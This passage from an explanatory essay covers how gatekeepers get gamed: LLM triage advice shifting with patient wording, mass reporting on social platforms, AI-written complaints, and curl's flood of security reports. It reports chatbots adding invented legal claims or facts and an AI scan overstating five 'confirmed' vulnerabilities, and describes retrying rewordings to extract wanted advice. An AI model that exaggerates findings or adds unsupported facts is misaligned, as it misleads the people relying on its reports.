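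In September 2026, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test in which ten doctors and five models judged whether patients should manage at home, be seen in person, or have a test or referral. The benchmark has 6,232 scenarios and 7,356 judgements from the doctors. The changes in tone were slight. For example, one added "really" to the description of a patient whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes.

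On the original messages, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the doctors' majority view 91.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than individual doctors did at 90.5 percent. Its accuracy fell by 10 points when the wording was dramatic. Part of that drop may come from comparing different cases, since only two of the datasets had versions with altered tone. The doctors' accuracy on tests and referrals was also lower on the dramatic messages, at 84.5 percent compared with 92.1 percent on the originals.

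A stricter comparison uses the same cases before and after rewording, limited to those in which the doctors' majority advice stayed the same. Accuracy on whether to see the patient in person fell by 16.3 points for Qwen2.5-32B, 12.5 for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 6 for GPT-4o, while MedGemma-27B's accuracy, which was already low, barely changed. These averages combine changes of tone with changes to the patient's gender, so they don't isolate the effect of dramatic wording. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) likewise found that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when gender or style changed.

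The two studies differ on whether rewording leads models to recommend more care or less. In the newer one, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and rewording often made this worse. The studies used different models and mostly different cases, and the earlier one looked specifically for reductions in recommended care. All of these models were old by late 2026, and current ones may be more consistent.

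Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) found that a consumer health chatbot recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. But it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, or impending respiratory failure to get evaluated within 24 to 48 hours, when they should have gone to the emergency department. If that pattern is general, someone who recites textbook stroke symptoms will get a more urgent response than someone with a real but less familiar emergency.

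These results don't give people a reliable way to word their symptoms to get the answer they want. Dramatic wording might bring more care or less, depending on the model and the case. But people can try again with different wording. If each rewording independently had a 13 percent chance of changing the advice, a patient who tried five versions would have an even chance of seeing it change at least once, and could then submit the version that gave the answer they wanted. Real attempts aren't independent, because the advice changes easily in borderline cases and hardly at all in clear ones. Retrying would therefore help most in borderline cases, where triage is already hardest. It is also easier with a consumer chatbot than with a clinic that keeps every message.

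The same instability affects people who can't adjust their wording to exploit it. In 2025, Gourabathina and colleagues used typos and extra spaces to imitate patients with limited English or little experience with computers, and hesitant wording to imitate patients with health anxiety. In a separate test with 1,333 simulated cases, typos, extra spaces and writing everything in lower case each lowered the accuracy of the models' diagnoses by around 7 percentage points. In the tests of treatment advice, extra spaces also led to about 7 percent more errors for women than for men.

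With a fixed form, these patients' spelling would not have mattered, but the form had no box for the asthma. Sampson and colleagues suggest adding a live chat to NHS 111 online so that patients can ask what a question means and mention anything the questions leave out.

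## Mass reporting and false flags in content moderation

People who report, or "flag", a social media post make a claim about somebody else and can do so together, whereas a patient who exaggerates on a triage form acts alone and describes their own symptoms. If the claim succeeds, the platform may remove the post or the whole account as well as having a moderator review it, so the target has the most to lose from a false flag.

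### How reports feed the queue

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses software to decide what its human reviewers see first. Meta (2024) lists three main factors: how much harm the content could do, how quickly people are sharing it, and how likely it is to break the rules. The number of reports is not among them. A report doesn't guarantee human review, because software decides some cases alone. Meta says its reviewers used to spend most of their time on reported content, and often too much of it on posts that were minor or clearly within the rules. TikTok also relies more on its own detection than on users. Its *Terms of Service Report* for late 2025 attributes the vast majority of its enforcement to proactive searches.

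Meta doesn't publish a formula, but a simple version would multiply the three factors:

priority = likelihood of a violation × severity × expected views.

When software ranks reported posts by multiplying the probability of a violation, its severity and the expected views, choosing a more serious report category can raise a post's priority nearly as much as mass reporting. Suppose a post has a 20 percent chance of breaking the rules, a severity of 2 out of 10, and 500 views still to come. Its priority is 0.2 × 2 × 500 = 200. If a different report category raised the severity to 8, the priority would be 800. Fifty more reports would raise the priority only if the software treated them as evidence of a violation, and even if they raised the probability to 100 percent, the priority would be 1,000.

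In April 2023 a Facebook user posted a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption in Polish that joked about suicide. Eleven people reported it 12 times. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, traced the reports in *Post in Polish targeting trans people*. Meta's software closed the first hate-speech report because the post scored low on severity and virality, then closed later ones as duplicates. Only two reports, both filed under suicide and self-injury, reached human reviewers, who left the post up. Meta removed it after the Board took the case, and agreed that it broke its rules on hate speech and its rules on suicide and self-injury.

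Reports can also expire before anyone reviews them. The Oversight Board's *Image of gender based violence* (2024) concerns a post that mocked a woman's injuries. A user reported it three times in February 2023, but nobody looked at it within 48 hours, so the system closed the report. The post stayed up for nearly two years in all.

### What a flag can express

Kate Crawford and Tarleton Gillespie (2016), in *What Is a Flag For?*, described the flag as a very thin form of complaint. Users choose from a list the platform wrote and usually can't explain how serious the problem is, how sure they are, or why it matters to them. A flag from someone who fears for their safety therefore looks the same as a flag from someone who dislikes the author's politics. Crawford and Gillespie also pointed out that groups use flags as a tactic, and that platforms can cite flags to justify removals they wanted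 to make anyway.

One person who reported the Polish post knew that its author had harassed transgender people before and had opened a new account after a suspension. That person could explain this in an appeal to the Board, but not by choosing a report category.

### Choosing the fastest category

An attentive user would learn from the Polish case to file every report under suicide and self-injury. The two people who used that label there were not gaming the system, because it was accurate, but someone who used it to report an ordinary insult would be, even if the insult deserved removal under another rule.

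Evidence that people deliberately choose the wrong category when reporting content is mostly circumstantial. Google's *EU DSA Report* counts legal notices in the European Union from September 2023 to February 2024. Of the 219,497 notices about Google Maps, 98 percent alleged defamation, and of the 469,390 about YouTube, 87 percent alleged copyright infringement. Many were surely genuine, but a business that wants a bad review removed has to choose a legal category, and defamation is the closest one whether or not the review is false.

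SafeJournalists' *Meta must urgently clarify recent restrictions affecting media and public-interest accounts* describes repeated copyright complaints in Albania in 2026 against photographs and videos of protests, followed by the loss or restriction of dozens of Instagram accounts linked to the protesters. Meta admitted on 4 September that it had removed some accounts by mistake, but didn't disclose how many or whether abusive reporting was the cause.

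### Whether numbers matter

Platforms deny that a crowd can get a post removed. Instagram tells users that the number of reports doesn't determine whether it removes something. TikTok said the same in a 2026 statement and dismissed the evidence for "mass-reporting services" as a few anecdotal opinions. But Kristoffer Rada, head of public policy at TikTok Philippines, told the news site Interaksyon that more reports might give a video more chances of review. Similarly, a programmer who had built a reporting bot told the Los Angeles Times (2021) that it could speed up a process that might otherwise take days, but couldn't bring down a video that had nothing wrong with it.

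That last claim holds only if reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose each report has a 10 percent chance of reaching a reviewer, and reviewers wrongly remove 5 percent of the innocent posts they see. A single false report then gets an innocent post removed 0.5 percent of the time. With 50 reports, a review is almost certain, so the risk rises to about 5 percent if the first review is final, and to about 22 percent if each report has its own chance of triggering a new review. Mass reporting therefore makes wrongful removal more likely even when reviewers ignore the number of reports.

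*Gender identity and nudity* (Oversight Board, 2023) describes an Instagram post by a transgender and non-binary couple in the United States who were raising money for surgery. Three users reported the post, and moderators found nothing wrong. After a fourth user reported it, another moderator removed it for sexual solicitation. Meta later called the removal an error. The Board doesn't suggest that the four users were working together.

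Merging duplicate reports would have protected the couple because the earlier decisions would have stood, but in Poland it protected the abusive post. The Board accepts that merging is reasonable at Meta's scale, but notes that it puts more pressure on Meta to get the first decision right, since that decision determines the outcome of every report grouped with it.

Reviewers' mistakes also cluster, so some targets are much easier to take down than the 5 percent in the example suggests. In January 2025 two users reported a Facebook page with about 90,000 followers that covered news in Somaliland. The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs* (2025) recounts that one reviewer took down the page for hateful conduct, along with four posts that nobody had reported. The owner appealed. Six reviewers, including the original one, carried out eight reviews of the four posts, and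 the removals stood every time. Meta's system closed the appeal about the page without anyone reading it. Meta eventually conceded that neither the page nor the posts had broken any rule. It blamed tired reviewers and a software fault that decided cases when moderators stepped away.

Nothing in the decision shows that the two reports were malicious, although the Board considers malicious reporting by people linked to the state a significant risk in Somaliland. If two reports are enough to silence a news page, an attacker can rely on poor review quality in the page's language instead of recruiting many people to report it.

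### Documented campaigns

Meta defines mass reporting as coordinated abuse of its reporting systems to get accounts or content wrongly taken down, typically to silence people. The clearest case it has published is a network it removed in Vietnam, which had falsely reported activists and other critics of the government (Meta, 2021). Members filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against their targets, mainly from real and duplicate accounts. Some also created accounts that impersonated a target, then reported the target's real account as the fake.

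Some recent attacks on journalists have used signals other than complaints. *Serbia*, by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, covers at least 12 attacks on the Instagram accounts of independent media and photojournalists between 8 and 30 January 2026. Attackers sent some accounts a sudden flood of fake followers, and Meta's software then suspended those accounts without anyone having to file a complaint. Press-freedom groups saw a similar influx in Albania that September, but their joint statement, printed as BH Novinari's *Albania*, acknowledges that no verified evidence shows who was responsible.

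These cases show that coordinated false reporting happens, but not how often. A target rarely learns whether reports prompted a removal, so researchers depend heavily on what targets suspect. Carolina Are's *Flagging as a Silencing Tool* (2024) is one of the few academic studies of the practice. It links malicious flagging to the removal of sexual content on Instagram and TikTok.

The platforms' overall error rates reveal little about mass reporting. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals below 0.1 percent of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram, rather than of everything removed, and people post hundreds of billions of items each quarter. Even a rate of 0.01 percent would mean 20 million mistakes in 200 billion items, and a few thousand targeted activists would not stand out among them. TikTok reports that it restored fewer than 5 percent of the videos it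 removed in late 2025, but that figure omits wrongful removals that nobody appealed or that TikTok upheld.

*The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found little misuse of abuse reports on Yahoo Answers, where human inspectors verified each one. The number of reports a user filed correlated strongly with the number upheld, although Yahoo didn't penalise false reports. That is reassuring about ordinary users, but a high correlation alone doesn't prove that reports were accurate, because it would be perfect even if inspectors rejected exactly half of every user's reports.

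### Weighting reporters by track record

One defence is to give more weight to people whose past reports were right. Facebook did this with reports of false news. In August 2018 the Washington Post reported that the company had begun to score users' trustworthiness from zero to one, partly because some people reported stories as false when they merely disagreed with them. A user's reports counted for more if fact-checkers had confirmed their earlier ones. Facebook denied having a single reputation score for each user and described the system as a defence against indiscriminate flagging.

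The simplest way to use a record of reporters' accuracy is to weight each report by how often that reporter has been right, then add up the weights. Suppose 50 accounts whose reports are right 5 percent of the time flag one post, and two people who are right 90 percent of the time flag another. The first post scores 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 and the second scores 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so the post flagged by the unreliable accounts still ranks higher.

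Adding up reports treats each one as a separate judgement. Suppose 1 percent of posts break the rules, and one report raises the probability that a post does so to 5 percent. Four independent reports of the same quality would raise it to about 88 percent. But if 50 people report a post on one organiser's instructions, their reports amount to a single judgement, and the probability stays at 5 percent.

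Survey statisticians have a standard correction for answers that aren't independent. If n reports have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reports. A ρ of 0 means that everyone judged alone, and a ρ of 1 means that they all copied the same judgement.

| Correlation, ρ | What 50 reports count as | Score at a weight of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
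| 0 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between the crowd's reports makes them weaker evidence than the two careful reporters', provided those two judged independently. The correction also limits what an attacker can gain by adding accounts. At a correlation of 0.1, no number of reports can count for more than 10 independent ones.

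The platform has to estimate how correlated the reports are, perhaps from reports that arrive within minutes of one another or accounts that keep reporting the same targets. Honest reports also arrive in bursts, for example when a video of a killing spreads. Discounting them is less harmful if a competent reviewer still promptly reviews the post once, because one review is enough.

New users have no record, and they can't build one if their reports start with no weight and never reach a reviewer. But if the starting weight is generous, attackers will open new accounts. A platform might treat each newcomer as someone who has already filed ten reports and got three right, which gives a weight of 0.3. Fifty new accounts would then score 15 before any discount, six times as much as the 50 accounts with bad records. A new account could file 50 false reports in a row before its weight fell to 0.05.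 Reviewing a random sample of newcomers' reports would let honest newcomers build a record without giving all newcomers much weight.

*TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok's US business removed more than 14 million fake accounts in a single quarter and blocked nearly 65 million spam accounts at sign-up. Giving more weight to reports from older accounts is only a partial defense against false reporting. Meta (2026) found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, and judged that someone was probably storing them until they aged. Neither company links these accounts to false reporting, but someone could use similar accounts, once aged, for that purpose.

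Attackers can also inflate their accuracy rates. An account that correctly reports nine pieces of obvious spam for every false report about an activist is still 90 percent accurate. Tracking accuracy separately for spam and hate speech would make this harder, but would leave platforms with fewer reports for judging a user in each category.

The record is also unreliable when reviewers make mistakes. All 11 people who reported the Polish post understood its joke and were right to report it, but a trust score based on Meta's decisions before the Board stepped in would have given them less weight.

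### The European rules

Under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a notice of illegal content must explain why the content is illegal and where to find it, and include a statement of good faith. The sender must normally give a name and email address, except when reporting certain sexual offences against children. This makes faking a notice a little harder, but it can deter honest people who fear retaliation. In a survey reported in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), some respondents asked platforms to verify that each flag came from a human, and some wanted flaggers' identities kept secret.

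The Act also creates trusted flaggers, organisations whose notices platforms must handle first. A national regulator grants the status to bodies that have relevant expertise, are independent of the platforms, and work accurately and objectively. It can withdraw the status if they stop meeting these conditions. Platforms don't have to score millions of strangers under this system, but the flaggers' work needs funding. *There is literally zero funding* (2026) finds that trusted flaggers lack resources and run into friction with platforms. The public database of moderation decisions also captures too little of their activity for outsiders to judge how well the system works.

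Some people can get a faster review through personal contacts at a platform. In the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed the threats only after she complained to employees she knew. The Board observed that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

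The Act requires platforms, after a warning, to stop processing notices for a reasonable period from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. The European Union's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the chapter that contains this rule, requires platforms to consider both the number of unfounded notices and their share of all the notices the person sent. A volunteer who files 400 notices and gets 5 percent wrong has sent 20 bad ones, while a malicious user who files 10 and gets 8 wrong has sent only 8. A platform that looked mainly at the count would suspend the volunteer before the malicious user.

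The European Union also makes platforms publish how many people they suspend for unfounded notices. Those totals can show how often platforms suspend people, but not whether they suspended the right ones. The rule doesn't cover every false flag, because it applies only to notices of illegal content, and many campaigns report posts under a platform's own rules about nudity or hateful conduct.

Critics worry that suspension could silence people who report often because they face abuse often. The word "manifestly" gives these reporters some protection, because the Act reserves it for notices that a layperson could see were baseless without real analysis. That protection is weakest for coded abuse. A reviewer who sees only curtains in the Polish post might consider a notice about it baseless, along with the next 20 notices from the same person.

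## When AI writes the urgent claim: complaints and security reports

Writing a good complaint letter, or the explanation that European law requires with a report of illegal content, used to take some time and knowledge. A language model can now write either in seconds, so a long, well-argued claim no longer shows that somebody worked on it.

A complaint that sounded like a lawyer's work used to suggest that the sender cared enough to pay for one, but a chatbot will write in the same tone for anybody. Katie Law, the principal of a charter high school in Wyoming, told Education Week (2025) about a complaint whose tone made her think at first that the parent had a lawyer. She now believes AI wrote it.

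The effort also kept numbers down. The British civic-technology charity mySociety points out in *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) that some people who might object to planning applications or write to their representatives don't, because doing so seems slow or seems to need expertise.

Suppose a complaints office gets 100 letters a week, 20 of them about serious problems, and has time to investigate 22. A detailed letter takes an evening to write. Seventy percent of the people with a serious problem write one, compared with 10 percent of the rest. The office investigates detailed letters first.

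| Who writes a detailed letter | Detailed letters | From people with a serious problem | Serious cases among the 22 investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI: 70% of serious cases, 10% of the rest | 22 | 14 | 14 |
| AI helps only the serious cases: 90% and 10% | 26 | 18 | About 15 |
| AI helps everyone: 90% and 90% | 90 | 18 | About 4 |

The old system missed six serious cases because the complainants lacked the time or skill to write a detailed letter. AI helps most of them write one. But if everybody else uses it too, detail no longer indicates a serious problem, and the office finds serious cases no more often than it would by picking letters at random. So the damage depends on who adopts AI as well as how many people do.

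### What happened to job applications

The best measurement of this loss comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short online jobs with a price and a written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that writes the proposal.

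Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker first opening a job post and applying for the job. Before ChatGPT this averaged only a minute and a half, and they had usable times for only 70 percent of applications. To measure the written signal, they had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it fitted that particular job. Near-copies of a worker's other proposals lost most of those points.

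Before ChatGPT, proposals that took longer to write scored higher, even among applications from the same worker. Workers who spent longer on an application were also more likely, if hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers apparently valued higher-scoring proposals, because a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of getting the job as much as asking for $26 less.

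| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average score with the site's AI tool | – | 11.9 |
| Value of a clearly better proposal, as a cut in price | $26 | $15 |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications per job that the employer considered | About 12 | About 17 |

Among proposals written with the site's tool, the link between effort and score reversed, so workers who spent longer got lower scores, perhaps because they edited the text by hand. Among the other proposals, the link remained positive but was weaker when Galdin and Silbert compared each worker's own applications. Some of those workers had probably used a chatbot elsewhere, which can't be seen in the site's data.

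Higher scores also stopped predicting five-star work. Effort still predicted it, but employers couldn't see effort directly, and proposals no longer revealed it. Scores were more spread out than before, so a gatekeeper could still rank AI-written letters from best to worst, even if the ranking had little to do with need.

To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. The simulation assumes that writing conveys nothing about ability, whereas real employers still gave it some weight. The results also depend on prices, because abler workers tended to need higher pay and lost out when employers had little except price to go on.

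The 19 percent figure doesn't apply to complaint offices, because they don't choose the cheapest complainant. Effort is also a weaker sign of merit in triage. Care over a job application resembles care over the job, but somebody in a crisis may manage only two lines, while a retired lawyer can write ten pages about a minor problem. Complaint offices therefore have less to lose than employers did when writing stops being a useful signal. The growth in applications is more directly relevant. Applications per job more than doubled, while the number that employers considered rose by less than half.

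### More complaints, or longer ones

Complaint handlers in Britain describe a similar increase. The BBC's *Surge in AI-assisted complaints putting extra strain on councils and schools* reported on 25 August 2026 that AI-written complaints were adding substantially to the workload of public bodies, with some running to dozens of pages and quoting acts of Parliament. HSJ's *Trusts see surge in AI-generated complaints* describes letters to NHS hospitals and other health services that contain inaccurate legal arguments and invented information. In *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, Thomas (2026) quotes officials at Newport City Council in Wales describing a "wave" that is "only growing". Wallace (2026) reports in *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints* that Ceredigion, another Welsh council, has changed its complaints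 policy in response.

These are mostly the impressions of staff, who judge from the look of a letter. Rhondda Cynon Taf Council, also in Wales, reported only "likely" use of AI in complaints about its social services (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*). Andrew Manna, a lawyer for American schools, told Education Week that administrators can never be sure. The letters staff recognise are also likely to be the worst ones. A resident who asks a chatbot for a short, plain letter and checks the result will probably go unnoticed. Staff may also suspect someone who has always written like a solicitor.

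The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman* (2026) reports that complaints overall rose 33 percent in a year, more than double the previous year's increase. The ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, whose office investigates complaints about English councils and social care, attributes the rise to a widening gap between what people expect from public services and what they get, and doesn't mention AI. The rise was consistent across every service the office covers. That could mean people are unhappier with services in general, or that complaining has become easier whatever the subject, so the count can't show how much AI contributed.

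Schools have the same difficulty. In *Why are schools getting more complaints than ever?* (Peirson-Hagger, 2026), a Cheshire headteacher said more complaints had reached a panel of governors in the last six to twelve months than in the previous ten years. Schools Week's *Huge rise in parent complaints driven by AI, headteachers warn* also quotes a lawyer, Claire Archibald, who calls complaints a symptom of failing relationships and poor communication. In a poll of 2,000 parents, more than a quarter thought relations between parents and schools had broken down.

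AI can add to an office's workload even when the number of complaints stays the same. Claire Pannell of Anthem Schools Trust, which runs 16 schools, told Tes, an education magazine, in July 2025 that a much larger share of complaints were clearly AI-written but that the total had not risen. Each one took longer to handle, partly because many made little sense and cited random legislation. If an office spends half an hour on each of 100 letters, it needs 50 hours. If 40 of those letters take an hour and a half each instead, it needs 90 hours.

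*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), the broadest survey so far, suggests that more complex requests are a more common problem than more numerous ones. It examined 2,288 services in 12 countries and found 84 surges that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. Requests had become more complex in 76 of these cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes in 42. These figures may overstate the difference, because long legalistic text is easier to blame on AI than a short form that somebody filled in with its help. The survey doesn't estimate how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released.

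The share of complaints that succeed would help separate the explanations. If services had become worse, an ombudsman should find fault about as often as before or more often. If AI mainly led people with weak cases to complain, the success rate should fall. In some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, the caseload rose by 55 percent in 2025, and the courts largely blamed AI. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants' chances of success had increased. A steady success rate would mean that many of the new cases were as sound as the old ones.

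Even a falling success rate would not prove that people were gaming the system. Most cases in the survey involved ordinary people acting in good faith, many of whom might not have known how to appeal without AI. A few were clearly dishonest, such as attempts to claim disability benefits in Brazil with AI-generated medical certificates. Others were organised campaigns that submitted information requests or challenges to voters' registrations in bulk.

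### Better words for a real problem

A chatbot can help people who have a real problem but can't explain it well, whom the old system served poorly. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1.13 million complaints made to the US finance regulator CFPB from 2015 to March 2024. By the end of that period, detection software classed 9.8 percent of complaints as very likely AI-written. The practice spread first in areas where more residents speak a language other than English at home.

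Financial firms granted some form of relief to 49.3 percent of complaints likely written with AI and 39.9 percent of those likely written without it. Because the two groups of people may differ in other ways, Shin and colleagues used local internet access and the share of residents who speak another language at home to predict who would use AI. They estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. This method is valid only if those two local features affect relief only through AI use. Neither had a significant link to relief before ChatGPT existed, which supports that assumption.

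The estimates also suggest that people who were otherwise less likely to get relief were more likely to use AI. In the earlier example, this would put the office nearer the second row of the table than the third, at least at first. In three online experiments with 1,010 participants, those playing complaint handlers were more willing to grant relief when AI had made a complaint clearer and more professional without changing the facts.

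Using AI this way is not gaming. But the experiments also show that handlers reward polish for its own sake, and people with weak cases can use AI to polish their complaints too. A company can refund one customer without reducing another's refund, but the time a specialist spends on one customer is unavailable to others. If every complaint were equally polished, polish wouldn't move anyone up the queue.

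AI can also exaggerate without the sender intending it. A resident who asks for help with a letter about missed bin collections may get one that alleges a breach of statutory duty, and may believe the allegation. *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026), from the information regulator ICO, notes that some AI-written requests for information misquote the law. An office that treated every false legal claim as an attempt to deceive would wrongly accuse many people who had trusted a chatbot.

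Some public bodies try to improve the letters instead. Dover District Council's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) to help write your complaint* gives residents a model prompt that asks for a concise account in date order, without legal terms. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not add any information that I have not provided." In *Using AI to Write Complaints*, Ombudsman Western Australia asks people to use their own words if they can, and offers phone help to anyone who can't.

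A software gatekeeper may respond to polish less than people do. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested two OpenAI models and a third system that gives a probability for each possible remedy. Language models instructed to keep every fact rewrote CFPB complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, education levels and social statuses. All three systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to changes in relevant facts than to changes in style. On new complaints, the share that received money differed by no more than half a percentage point between groups. Shin and colleagues' 6.9-point difference isn't directly comparable, because it covers relief of any kind and compares AI-written complaints with human-written ones.

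Basing triage on facts protects an organisation only if the facts are true. Priest tested how the systems respond to facts by having a model add a documented bank error and a financial loss to some complaints. The systems could not detect that the error was invented. A chatbot can write a false claim as easily as a polite sentence, so a system that ignores style but can't check evidence gives dishonest people a reason to fake the facts.

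Honest people can also end up with false facts in their complaints. Two other language models checked a sample of the rewrites. One found a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3 percent of them and the other in 11.7 percent, although the rewriting instructions were to change nothing. In the main test, two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 percent of the time, even when neither checker found a significant change.

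Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before a model made a decision. With the older OpenAI model, this removed about nine-tenths of the gaps linked to education and social status and kept almost all of the model's sensitivity to facts. But it reversed two of the gaps in the third system, and it didn't make decisions about individual complaints more consistent.

### The curl bug bounty

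Security reports are a rare case where experts can test AI-written claims, by checking them against the code. The clearest record comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of phones, cars and other devices. In April 2019 the project began paying for reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a website that manages such programmes. In *Death by a thousand slops*, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2025), wrote that the project had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities by July 2025.

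That is about $1,100 for each vulnerability. If one AI-written report in 200 earned that much, each report would bring in about $5.50 on average, enough for some people to spend a few minutes with a chatbot. Only reports claiming a security flaw could earn money, and many on Stenberg's list of junk reports claimed serious ones, such as a bug that lets an attacker run code on somebody else's machine. HackerOne lowered the reputation of users who sent bad reports, but those users could open new accounts.

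Each report took up much more of the project's time than the sender's. Three or four members of its seven-person security team looked at every report, each spending between half an hour and three hours, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. As of early July, only about 5 percent of the 2025 submissions had turned out to be genuine, so the team read about 20 reports, and spent 30 to 240 hours, for each real vulnerability.

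Stenberg classed about 20 percent of submissions as AI "slop". Roughly another 75 percent were neither genuine nor obviously AI-written, though he suspected AI in many of those too. Many senders seemed to believe they were helping, so he doubted that ending rewards would stop the flood.

The curl project ended its bug bounties on 31 January 2026, five days after Stenberg announced the decision in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

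By 22 April, slop was "not a problem anymore", Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), even though almost every report now used AI to some degree. The share of reports that the team confirmed had recovered to around 15 or 16 percent. By late May the project was getting more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, *curl up 2026 summary*, 2026). The bottom two rows of this table are calculated from the other two.

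| | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | About 2 | 7 or more |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | About 5% | 15–16% |
| Confirmed per week | About 0.1 | About 1 |
| Not confirmed per week | About 1.9 | About 6 |

The team was therefore dealing with about three times as many unconfirmed reports as before, even though the junk reports had stopped. Most were presumably detailed accounts of ordinary bugs or honest mistakes, which take longer to dismiss than junk. The figure for confirmed reports may be too low, since in late May, halfway through the release cycle, twelve vulnerabilities were already waiting for the next release. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on security reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

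Better AI tools probably account for much of the improvement in curl's security reports, though ending rewards may well have driven off people who only wanted money. AI tools were improving in the same months, and over eight to ten months, AI scans of curl's code had led to between two and three hundred bug fixes. The project also changed how it took reports, trying GitHub, a site for sharing code, before returning to HackerOne in March without rewards. Stenberg dates the change in quality to that return, a month or more after the money stopped. He also polled other open-source developers informally, and a summary of the post lists the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django among dozens of projects with the same trend. Curl's decision about rewards can't explain a change in so many other projects. Comparing projects that kept their bounties with projects that ended them would better show the effect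 of ending rewards.

Better tools still produce exaggerated findings. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws, used it to scan curl's code. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

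The curl case shows how AI-written reports can overload the experts behind an automated gatekeeper, even when the reports are honest and fairly good. It doesn't show whether such reports would get past the gatekeeper itself, because people did most of the triage at curl. The maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July 2026, though paying customers kept their support. Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a later report of a flaw serious enough for the team to bring forward its October release. If the finder had tried to submit it in July, they would have found a notice on HackerOne's page to come back in August.

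## What happens when the gatekeeper is retrained on gamed signals

As people learn what works, they change how they write, and a gatekeeper trained on older messages gets worse at sorting new ones. Operators commonly respond by retraining it on recent messages. But people wrote some of those to get past the old model, so the new model may treat the wording that worked as an ordinary sign of urgency. The next person would then have to sound a little more urgent to reach a human.

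### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the theory of such loops. A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the outcome. For example, if a bank predicts that an applicant may default and charges a higher interest rate, default becomes more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), which depends on θ, the settings of the model in use. Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, a measure of how badly model θ predicts case z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that appear once it is in use:

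PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

An optimal point is a model with the lowest performative risk. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because no other model has a lower loss on the data that this one produces. Strategic classification, with its single round of best responses, is a special case of performative prediction. The designer who expected gaming and raised the helpline's threshold was looking for an optimal point, whereas a team that only refits its model every month can at best reach a stable one.

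Perdomo and colleagues show that the two can differ with an example about a biased coin, and the same arithmetic fits a support desk. Suppose the desk gets equal numbers of two kinds of request, A and B. Without seeing a model's prediction, staff would log 60 percent of A and 40 percent of B as urgent. Seeing the prediction shifts each rate up or down by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50 percent. If the model predicts 60 percent for A, staff log 62 percent. Retraining raises the prediction to 62 percent, and staff then log 62.4 percent. With further retraining, the prediction and the logged rate converge at 62.5 percent, the stable point.

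The optimal model predicts 66.7 percent for A, and staff log 63.3 percent. Its prediction is more than three points too high, yet its average squared error is 0.2333, slightly lower than the stable model's 0.2344. The higher prediction pushes the staff's decisions further from 50:50, which makes them easier to predict. If μ is the real departure from one half (0.1) and ε is the strength of the lean (0.2), the stable model predicts a departure of μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one μ/(1 − 2ε). Neither model predicts the 60 percent that staff would have logged on their own.

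### When repeated retraining settles

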